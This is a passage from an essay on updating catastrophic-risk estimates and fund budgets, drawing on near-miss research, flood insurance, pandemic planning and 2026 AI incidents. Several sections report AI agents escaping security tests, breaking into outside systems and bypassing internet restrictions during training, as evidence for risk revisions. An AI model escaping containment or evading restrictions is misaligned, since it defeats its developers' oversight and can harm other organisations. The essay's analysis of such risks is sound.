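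The American timetable is at the other extreme. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, part of the U.S. Code, required a report within a year of 23 December 2022 and requires another every ten years. Each report must include expert estimates of the risk over the next 30 years, a list of threats that covers even very unlikely ones, and a forecast of whether the risk will change significantly within ten years. These are good requirements, and a ten-year interval is often short enough for natural hazards, since the largest kind of volcanic eruption happens only about once in 15,000 years.

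Keeping the list and its probabilities up to date matters a great deal for AI. In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, which RAND prepared to support the first report, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) called the likelihood of an AI catastrophe deeply uncertain and could not say with any confidence how the risk would change over the next decade. Their summary of possible countermeasures lists none for response and recovery after an AI catastrophe, because they thought it too uncertain how one might unfold. Two years later, Britain was planning for incidents with autonomous AI. Willis and colleagues recommend continual monitoring, but the law doesn't require another full report until 2033.

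AI companies work to shorter deadlines. Anthropic promises a Risk Report every three to six months, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the reports should include threat models, evidence and reviews of past decisions. Those reviews are the closest any of these systems comes to the fund's record of errors. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its independent trust the power to request an outside review of the reports and to approve the reviewers.

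The policy behind the reports has also changed quickly. The April change was version 3.2, and version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Frequent updates are sensible in a fast-moving field, but progress can be hard to judge when a company revises its standards as often as its risk estimates. Each report should therefore assess the company against both the previous and the new version of the policy.

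The EU's code of practice, which developers sign voluntarily, requires updates both on set dates and after certain events. A developer must update its report on a model early if something seriously undermines its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. Legal deadlines for reporting incidents are shorter. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, and the RAISE Act gives them 72 hours.

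The reports due by these deadlines supply evidence for a list, but neither state's law requires anyone to publish a new probability estimate after an incident. SB 53 also counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, although some cases of AI deceiving its developer count without such harm. Many of the near misses that would change C's probability could therefore go unreported. A fund that needs reports of these near misses may have to make them a condition of its grants or contracts.

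### Testing the procedure on the Hugging Face breach

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the kind of event that should trigger a revision, but it is evidence about only some entries on a list. The chain of events in the hospital scenario shows how to tell which ones. The "before" column gives percentages an estimator might have chosen in June 2026, and the "after" column gives one plausible revision. Both sets of figures are invented.

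| Step | Before | After | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents escape from a security test | 20% | 40% | It has now happened at a leading developer. |
| They copy themselves to outside servers and break into the hospitals' software supplier | 5% | 10% | They entered another company's systems, though not a hospital supplier's. |
| The developer fails to halt every copy within 72 hours | 50% | 70% | OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. |
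| Hospital systems fail badly enough to meet the threshold | 20% | 20% | The breach provides no evidence about hospitals. |
| **Whole chain** | **0.1%** | **0.56%** | |

The total rises more than fivefold, although no single step more than doubles. The third step probably deserves the most attention, because a developer can't stop its agents if it doesn't know they have escaped. The fund could pay for drills that begin with an unexplained attack on another company, so that staff have to work out where it came from.

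The breach should leave several other probabilities almost unchanged. It is no evidence that AI models can help someone make a virus, so B's figure should stay the same, and so should the figure for AI fraud. The breach should also have little effect on forecasters who already expected AI systems to cause serious cyberattacks, as many on the LEAP panel did, because an event should change people's estimates only to the extent that it surprises them.

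C's probability is harder to update. If the breach counts as a near miss, the fund's calculation raises the probability to 0.34%. But OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability at the time, and an escape from a hacking test might be fairly common even in the safer world. If such near misses happened there in 40% of years instead of 10%, the estimate would rise only to 0.12%. The fund should decide what counts as a near miss before one occurs, because afterwards everyone will know which definition favours their own package.

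An incident can also make a later catastrophe less likely. Some of the forecasters on the LEAP panel expected warning events to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. After the breach, OpenAI promised money for cyber defence and paused some of its training. The breach is a reason to think the danger was greater than estimators had believed, and the response, if it lasts, is a reason to think it has since fallen. Estimators should record these two effects separately, because a single combined figure would not show how the risk would change if the company relaxed its precautions.

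It would be useful to know how far the breach moved expert opinion, but LEAP's surveys can't yet show this. The ninth wave, which covered catastrophe, closed a month before the attack, and the tenth was about AI's benefits. The Institute's forecasts by AI models began too late to give an earlier figure for comparison. A funder could pay the Institute to ask the same people the ninth wave's questions again, in the same words. For the next incident, the funder could arrange in advance for a short survey within two weeks and another six months later.

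The wording of a forecasting question also mattered in June. The median expert had given a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute ruled that this didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models. That ruling fits the question's terms, but an estimator should still raise her forecast, since a government that restricts a model after its release may well restrict the next one before release. A list that recorded only whether each threshold had been met would leave out this evidence.

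### How far the budget should move

New estimates can suddenly change what the fund should buy. After a near miss, C's first package avoids $13.50 of loss per dollar and a second avoids about $6.75, compared with $2.40 for B's package. Under the fund's ranking rule, all $100 million should then go to C, and the people preparing for a pandemic would lose their jobs even though the near miss had nothing to do with pandemics.

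If the estimate is right, moving B's $50 million to C would avoid an extra $218 million of expected loss a year, so a six-month delay would cost about $109 million. But the estimate depends on how common near misses are in the safer world. If they actually occur in 40% of years, a second package for C returns $2.38 per dollar, slightly less than B's, and the money should stay with B. It is worth spending a few weeks checking that frequency before dismissing anyone.

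Cuts deserve more caution than increases, because closing a team is quicker than rebuilding one. After two years without a near miss, moving C's money to A would avoid about $21 million more expected loss in the next year. But a near miss during that year still has an 11% chance of happening, and it would raise C's probability to 0.14%. If the fund then needed a year to rebuild the team, it would avoid $182 million less loss than if it had kept the team. An 11% chance of that outcome costs about $20 million on average, which cancels almost all the gain from closing the team, even before the cost of recruiting new people.

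Suddenly withdrawing funding can damage a field, as happened in nuclear arms control. The MacArthur Foundation had provided about 45% of the field's funding before it pulled out, according to Ord. Experts had to leave for other careers when he thought they were needed more than at any time in three decades. The foundation may have had good reasons to leave, but a slower exit would have given other donors time to replace its money.

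The fund could use a few simple rules to avoid this:

- It cuts a package by no more than a quarter in one scheduled revision, unless the team agrees to a faster change.
- It closes a package only after two scheduled revisions in a row have ranked it too low, so that C doesn't lose and regain its team as its estimate moves between 0.049% and 0.051%.
- It keeps $10 million of its yearly budget for triggered revisions, and spends whatever is left at the end of the year on the best remaining package.

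The reserve lets the fund act within days without taking money from B. But it would leave only $45 million for each of the two main packages in an ordinary year, a real cost if no trigger occurs. The limit on cuts is cheaper. If the new estimate of 0.04% for C is correct, moving a quarter of C's money would prevent about $16 million less in losses in the first year than moving all of it.

Such limits can also protect work that has become useless, which was Quiggin's complaint about the Y2K plans that nobody reconsidered. The fund should therefore be able to override the limits when independent reviewers agree that the evidence is strong. If researchers showed that a step in C's chain of events could not happen, the fund should pay the team for its notice period and close the package that year.

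## Recognising complacency, neglected risks and attention that follows the news

A fund can revise its list on schedule and still get the risks wrong, because people misread evidence about rare disasters in predictable ways. They take a lucky escape as proof of safety. They treat a small probability as zero, or stop thinking about the probability once the harm is frightening enough. They worry most about whatever was last in the news. These habits are hard to spot because a sensible estimate also falls after good news and rises after a disaster.

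### Complacency after a lucky escape

When a hurricane turns away at the last moment, many people on the coast conclude that they were safe, when in fact they were lucky. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argue that managers make this mistake because they count near misses as successes. They asked students and NASA staff to rate the manager of a space mission that had succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and much higher than the one whose mission failed.

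In another experiment, all the participants saw the same data on failures, but only some also read about earlier near misses. Those who did made riskier choices. The near misses gave them no good reason to, because a part with a known 5% chance of failing still has a 5% chance after three near misses.

Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, ran similar experiments on floods and hurricanes. Participants who had escaped flood damage by chance chose less insurance than the others, and some chose none, according to Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*. In the second part, those who had escaped before were less willing to evacuate. The participants included experts in risk and natural disasters, who made the same mistake as the public, so a fund can't assume that its estimators will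 avoid it. But nobody's house was in danger, so the experiments are better evidence of the error's direction than of its size.

Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied reactions to near misses using stories about a house and a cruise threatened by a hurricane, and an oil rig threatened by a storm. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, explains that people take fewer precautions after a near miss they see as a disaster avoided, and more after one they see as a disaster that almost happened. She believes a near miss mainly changes how bad the consequences seem, and has less effect on how likely people think the event is. Complacency could therefore lower an entry's loss range without changing its probability, so reviewers should check both.

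Repeated escapes can make a fault seem normal. NASA's engineers designed the space shuttle's heat shield on the assumption that no debris would hit it. Foam from the fuel tank did hit it, but the shuttles kept landing safely. In an article for Engineers Ireland, the forensic engineer Sean Brady writes that NASA came to treat the strikes as a maintenance problem instead of a threat to the crew. In 2003 a piece of foam the size of a briefcase damaged Columbia's wing, and all seven astronauts died. Foam had struck the shuttle on at least seven earlier launches, according to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014). By the surgeons' calculation, even after seven escapes, up to 35% of such strikes could still end in disaster.

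Brady's other example is Toyota. Complaints about unwanted acceleration usually make up less than 10% of all complaints about a car. For the Toyota Camry, the share rose from below 10% in 2000 to almost 50% in 2009, after Toyota introduced a new accelerator system in 2001. Each complaint described a near miss, in which a car sped up but no one died in a crash. In 2009 a Lexus, which Toyota also makes, accelerated out of control and people died. Publicity may have inflated the 2009 figure, but Toyota could have investigated long before then.

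### When a lower estimate is justified

A near miss can be good news if a safeguard stopped the harm. Suppose an AI developer's agents try to reach an outside network 40 times in a year, and the network block stops them every time. That record is compatible, at the 95% level, with the block failing in at most 7.5% of attempts, so the developer has learned something useful about it. Now suppose the agents get through once, but the server they try to attack happens to be switched off. The block has failed, and the developer should raise its estimate even though the harm was zero in both cases. (These figures are invented.)

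A reviewer can therefore ask what stopped the harm, and whether it would work again. If nobody can name a safeguard, the risk estimate shouldn't fall. An organisation is probably complacent if its staff rate incidents by the damage done, or keep waiving the same safety rule because nothing went wrong last time. Drills can also give false comfort. A perfect record over three years of monthly drills suggests that the drills are too easy, because even a team that passes 90% of its drills has only a 2% chance of passing 36 in a row.

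Brady's remedy is to write down how a system should perform, record how it does perform, and investigate any difference. The French nuclear operator EDF does this by investigating even slight anomalies at its plants and publishing what it finds. An AI developer might expect no outside connections during a sealed test, so it would need to explain even a harmless one. A fund could also ask reviewers to rate an incident before they learn how it ended.

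There is some evidence that managers can help an organisation recognise near misses. Researchers including Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University examined problems recorded on unmanned NASA missions between 1989 and 2010. BYU News reports that NASA recognised more near misses when its leaders emphasised safety and the importance of the project. Leaders also talk more about safety after an accident, so other things may have changed at the same time. Still, the finding suggests that a manager who wants to hear about near misses has to show that safety matters more than the schedule.

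Even organisations that study near misses overlook some of them. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, by Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), concerns American airlines, which Madsen thinks pay more attention to near misses than any other industry. According to The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016), the airlines improved their procedures after accidents, including other companies', but learned from near misses only when the signs of major risk were obvious. AI developers should likewise expect to overlook near misses that look harmless.

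### Rounding small risks down to zero

People also misjudge risks that have given them no near misses. In a laboratory experiment published in 1993, McClelland, Schulze and Coursey asked people to bid for insurance against unlikely losses. Many offered nothing, while others offered far more than the expected loss. People may need to feel that a risk is worth thinking about before they do any arithmetic, and a 1% chance often doesn't seem worth thinking about.

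Frightening outcomes cause the opposite mistake, called probability neglect. In 2001 the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay to avoid an electric shock. The median answer was $7 for a 1% chance of a shock and $10 for a 99% chance. When the threat was losing $20, the answers were $1 and $18. People therefore considered the probability when they might lose money but largely ignored it when they might be shocked. The payments were imaginary, but a committee discussing human extinction could easily make the same mistake with a real budget.

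Flood insurance provides evidence from real decisions. According to Bradt, Kousky and Wing (2021), only about 20% of the New York households that Hurricane Sandy flooded in 2012 had flood insurance, and the share in the Houston area was similar when Hurricane Harvey struck in 2017. Some of the uninsured may have expected government aid or found the price too high, so low coverage doesn't prove that they ignored the danger.

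Describing a risk as "negligible" instead of giving a number suggests that people have rounded it to zero. A budget of zero is weaker evidence, because it can result from comparing what the money would achieve elsewhere, as it did when the invented fund chose to spend nothing on AI fraud. To detect probability neglect, a reviewer could show one group of budget-setters an entry with a yearly chance of 0.1% and another group the same entry with 1%. The same preparation is worth ten times as much at 1%, so if both groups offer about the same amount, they are ignoring the probability.

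One remedy for rounding down is to state the risk over a longer period. Insurance Journal's *How to Increase Flood Insurance Take-Up Using Behavioral Economics Insights* (2021) advises insurers to replace "a 1-in-100-year flood" with "a greater than 1-in-5 chance of flooding in the next 25 years". A yearly chance of 1% adds up to about 22% over 25 years, and a yearly chance of 0.1% adds up to about 2.5%. In experiments with real money at stake, people bought more insurance when they saw the chance over many years. But AI systems change too quickly to assume the risk stays constant for 25 years, so an AI list should use a shorter period, perhaps five years, and keep the yearly figure next to it.

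### Britain's plans for influenza

An organisation can also neglect one form of a danger it takes seriously. Before Covid-19, British officials treated pandemic influenza as one of the country's gravest risks but expected much less harm from other new diseases. According to CLTR, the 2017 National Risk Register estimated that such a disease could cause up to 100 deaths. Covid-19 later killed more than 200,000 people in Britain.

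The official Covid-19 inquiry reported on these preparations in July 2024 and concluded that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Two other coronaviruses, SARS and MERS, had already caused deadly outbreaks abroad, so the inquiry considered a coronavirus pandemic foreseeable and called its absence from the risk assessments a fundamental error. The government's only pandemic strategy, from 2011, was out of date. Britain had largely escaped SARS and MERS, which may have reassured officials as a hurricane that misses a house reassures its owner.

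The inquiry recommended that officials assess a wider range of scenarios instead of relying on a single reasonable worst case. It also recommended having outsiders challenge the plans and holding a national pandemic exercise at least every three years. These are sensible ways to fix a list that omits part of a danger, but they won't be properly tested until the next pandemic.

Risk estimates can go unrevised even after a disaster. CLTR pointed out that the 2023 register still took its pandemic figures from the 2011 influenza strategy, with 4% of people with symptoms needing hospital treatment and 2.5% dying. The government's own modelling group had warned in 2018 that a higher death rate was possible. One set of influenza figures can't represent every disease that might cause a pandemic, even though the 2.5% figure isn't absurdly low (Covid-19 killed a smaller share of those it infected).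 A list of AI risks would repeat the mistake if all its loss-of-control scenarios began with an escape from a security test just because that is what happened in July 2026.

### Attention that follows the last disaster

The best evidence that people's attention follows events comes from American flood insurance. In *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, Gallagher (2013) tracked insurance purchases through 643 flood disasters over 18 years. The government sets the price and doesn't raise it when a home floods, so changes in purchases mostly reflect changes in what homeowners believe about flood risk.

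After a flood, the share of people with insurance rose by up to 9% in the communities it hit. The increase then shrank and was no longer detectable after nine years. In communities that stayed dry but watched the same local television stations, the increase was a third as large. It was just as large when the flooded town had a very different history of floods from their own, even though a flood there was little evidence about their own risk.

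A new flood should change beliefs only slightly where people have long records. In an invented example, a town has had five floods in 50 years, and another the next year raises the average from 10% a year to 11.8%. Someone who remembers only the last ten years, which had one flood, would raise their estimate from 10% to 18.2%, then become less worried with each year without a flood. Gallagher tested whether homeowners were using the full record since 1958 and found that they weren't. They might have forgotten earlier floods, or moved in recently and never known about them. Insurance purchases returned to normal faster in towns with growing populations, which is some evidence for the second explanation. High staff turnover at an AI company could have the same effect, unless new employees can read why earlier ones were worried.

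Newer evidence shows that the reaction doesn't always fade. In *Learning from experience*, Petkov and Ortega (2025) found that the increase in purchases after a large storm disappeared within three years inside the official flood zone but lasted just outside it. A likely reason is that people inside the zone already knew they were at risk, while those outside it learned something new from the storm. If so, attention lasts longer when an event gives people new evidence than when it reminds them of a risk they already knew about.

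Government spending also follows disasters. US spending against terrorism, including spending abroad, rose from $16 billion in 2001 to $260 billion in 2008, and then fell. In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina, 30% of New Orleans residents named flood prevention as one of their two main priorities for rebuilding. Two years later, only 2% of the city's voters called it their top concern. The surveys asked different questions, which explains some of the drop, but probably not all of it.

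Some of this spending makes sense. It is cheaper to strengthen a building while repairing it, and an attack can reveal an enemy's ability to carry out another. Politicians also have a reason to act while a disaster is recent, because voters prefer relief. A reviewer can detect harmful drift by comparing changes in the budget with changes in the risk estimates. If spending on pandemics falls after a cyberattack but nobody has lowered the pandemic estimate, the cut is probably a reaction to the news.

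Gallagher suggests multi-year or automatically renewed insurance contracts, which would keep people covered after their fear fades. He didn't test them, and he warns that they could lock people into policies they bought in a panic. A fund that gives a response team a five-year contract after a disaster should therefore include a review at which it can end the contract.

### A survey that moved eight places in a year

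The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) illustrates how hard it is to separate attention from evidence. In its yearly survey of experts and leaders, "geoeconomic confrontation" (the use of tariffs, sanctions and similar tools against rivals) rose eight places to rank as the most severe risk over the next two years.

Some of the evidence was new. The United States imposed sweeping tariffs in April 2025, after the previous survey, and governments extended sanctions and investment bans to more industries. The Forum also cites older evidence, noting that countries now bring about a third as many disputes to the World Trade Organization as they did before its appeals body stopped working in 2019. It had already warned about trade conflict in its 2025 report.

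The ranking doesn't show how much opinion changed. Suppose nine risks have average severity scores between 4.5 and 4.9. A rise of half a point could move the lowest above the other eight. The respondents were probably right to worry more about trade conflict, but a jump of eight places doesn't justify multiplying its estimated probability or its budget. A funder would need to ask the same people each year for a probability and any evidence that changed their minds.

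### The training pauses of 2026

AI developers reacted strongly to the break-ins of 2026. For two weeks in August, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. It also delayed its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during tests, stopped outside tests of their hacking ability and paused riskier training exercises for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September, an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. The company said it would pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

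A sceptic could see these pauses as reactions to events. Many forecasters already expected AI systems to cause serious cyberattacks, so the break-ins shouldn't have shocked AI developers. Anthropic's break-ins dated back to April, but it disclosed them only on 30 July, after the Hugging Face breach had made headlines. OpenAI's first pause lasted two weeks, and another agent got past its controls the next month.

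The pauses also look like sound updating. The incidents showed that particular safeguards had failed, which a general forecast of cyberattacks could not have shown. Both companies paused risky activities rather than all their work. OpenAI said it would restart the training it paused in September only once it was confident in additional safeguards. It also shelved the public release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of internal test results, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). That decision is the best evidence for this reading, because the company acted on a test before the model had caused any public accident.

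The companies' internal records could help show whether they respond to danger or to publicity. Suppose a developer had 12 near misses of equal severity, four of which reached the press. If it paused work after three of those four but after only one of the other eight, it was probably reacting to publicity. If it paused equally often in both groups, it was probably reacting to the danger. Journalists tend to report the worst incidents, so the comparison needs severity ratings from people who don't know which incidents became public.

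The restart will also help show whether a company has updated its beliefs or is reacting to attention. A company that has updated can name the test its safeguards must pass and will wait even if the public loses interest, while one reacting to attention will tend to restart when the headlines stop. A reviewer should check a year later whether the new safeguards are still in use and whether the companies kept staff working on less newsworthy dangers, such as biological misuse. Until the companies publish such records, either explanation fits the August pauses, while the September decisions look somewhat more like updating.

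Attention after an incident can still be useful if people have prepared for it. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that countries probably won't agree on serious international rules for AI until a crisis makes inaction too damaging. They note that Chernobyl led to agreements on nuclear safety, and the financial crisis of 2007–08 to new banking rules. They want governments to draft treaties in advance, agree on which AI risks are unacceptable, and give national AI safety institutes a formal role in emergencies. Their cases suggest that rules made after a crisis work best when they build on existing institutions and expertise. But they chose cases in which a crisis mostly led to action, and they accept that crises don't reliably produce good rules.

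### False alarms and inflated threats

People trying to avoid complacency can overcorrect. After the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, Japan shut down its reactors, and electricity prices rose by 37% on average over four years. The economist Matthew Neidell and his colleagues estimate that as many as 4,500 people may have died because they could no longer afford enough heating. Models of the accident's radiation predict about 130 deaths from cancer worldwide. The shutdown may have prevented another accident, but its harms were much easier to overlook than the accident.

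AI has had false alarms too. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear that people would use it to produce deceptive text. It released the model that November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay was a reasonable precaution, because it did little harm and OpenAI had presented the danger as uncertain. But the episode gave later sceptics an example of a warning about harm that did not happen.

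AIHA's *Interpreting near misses*, from an American association for workplace health specialists, points out that most people see near misses as false alarms until something bad happens. False alarms may do less than many people fear to make the public ignore the next warning. In 1996, people in South Carolina evacuated before Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. According to Dillon, the researchers Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter found that this false alarm played only a minor role in people's decisions about Hurricane Fran later that year. This also suggests that the near-miss effect can be weaker in real emergencies than in experiments. But this was a single false alarm, and people might react differently after ten.

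A long record of failed warnings can show that somebody exaggerated, but a single one can't. A fund should therefore require people to attach a probability and a date to each warning, and keep count of which warnings come true. Nobody should reward people for being right if they refused to give a probability, because their warnings could never have been shown to be wrong.

Some critics think discussing AI catastrophes is a distraction. In March 2023 the AI researchers Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues responded to an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. They argued that talk of hypothetical future dangers drew attention away from harms AI companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers and concentrating power. If politicians have time for only one AI law, one about extinction could displace one about discrimination or fraud.

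Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophes, but no less worried about present harms. The experiments measured worry, so they can't show whether politicians and funders can address both with limited budgets and parliamentary time.

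A fund can answer the critics better by including present harms on its list and comparing them by the same rule, as the invented fund already does with AI fraud. But a ranking in dollars or deaths will still undercount harms such as discrimination, and the fund should say so instead of treating them as small.

### Signs a reviewer can check

Each sign in the table can have an innocent explanation, so it is a reason to ask for more evidence before accusing anyone of poor judgement.

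| Sign | What may be wrong | Innocent explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| An entry's figures have stayed the same for years | People have stopped thinking about the risk | The evidence hasn't changed | The date and reasons for the last estimate |
| Staff record lucky escapes as successes | Complacency | A safeguard worked | Which safeguard stopped the harm, and how often it has worked |
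| Nobody fails a drill | The drills are too easy | The team is excellent | The result of a harder drill set by an outsider |
| Staff keep waiving the same safety rule | A dangerous fault has come to seem normal | The rule is out of date | Whether anyone estimated the risk before waiving it |
| An entry has the word "negligible" instead of a number | Somebody has rounded the risk to zero | The chance really is tiny | The highest plausible probability, and what preparation would be worth at that level |
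| Money tracks headlines | Attention has replaced evidence | The headlines reported new evidence | The response to equally serious events that stayed out of the news |
| Warnings never come true | Somebody is inflating the threat | Each warning had a low probability | The number of warnings and the probability given to each |
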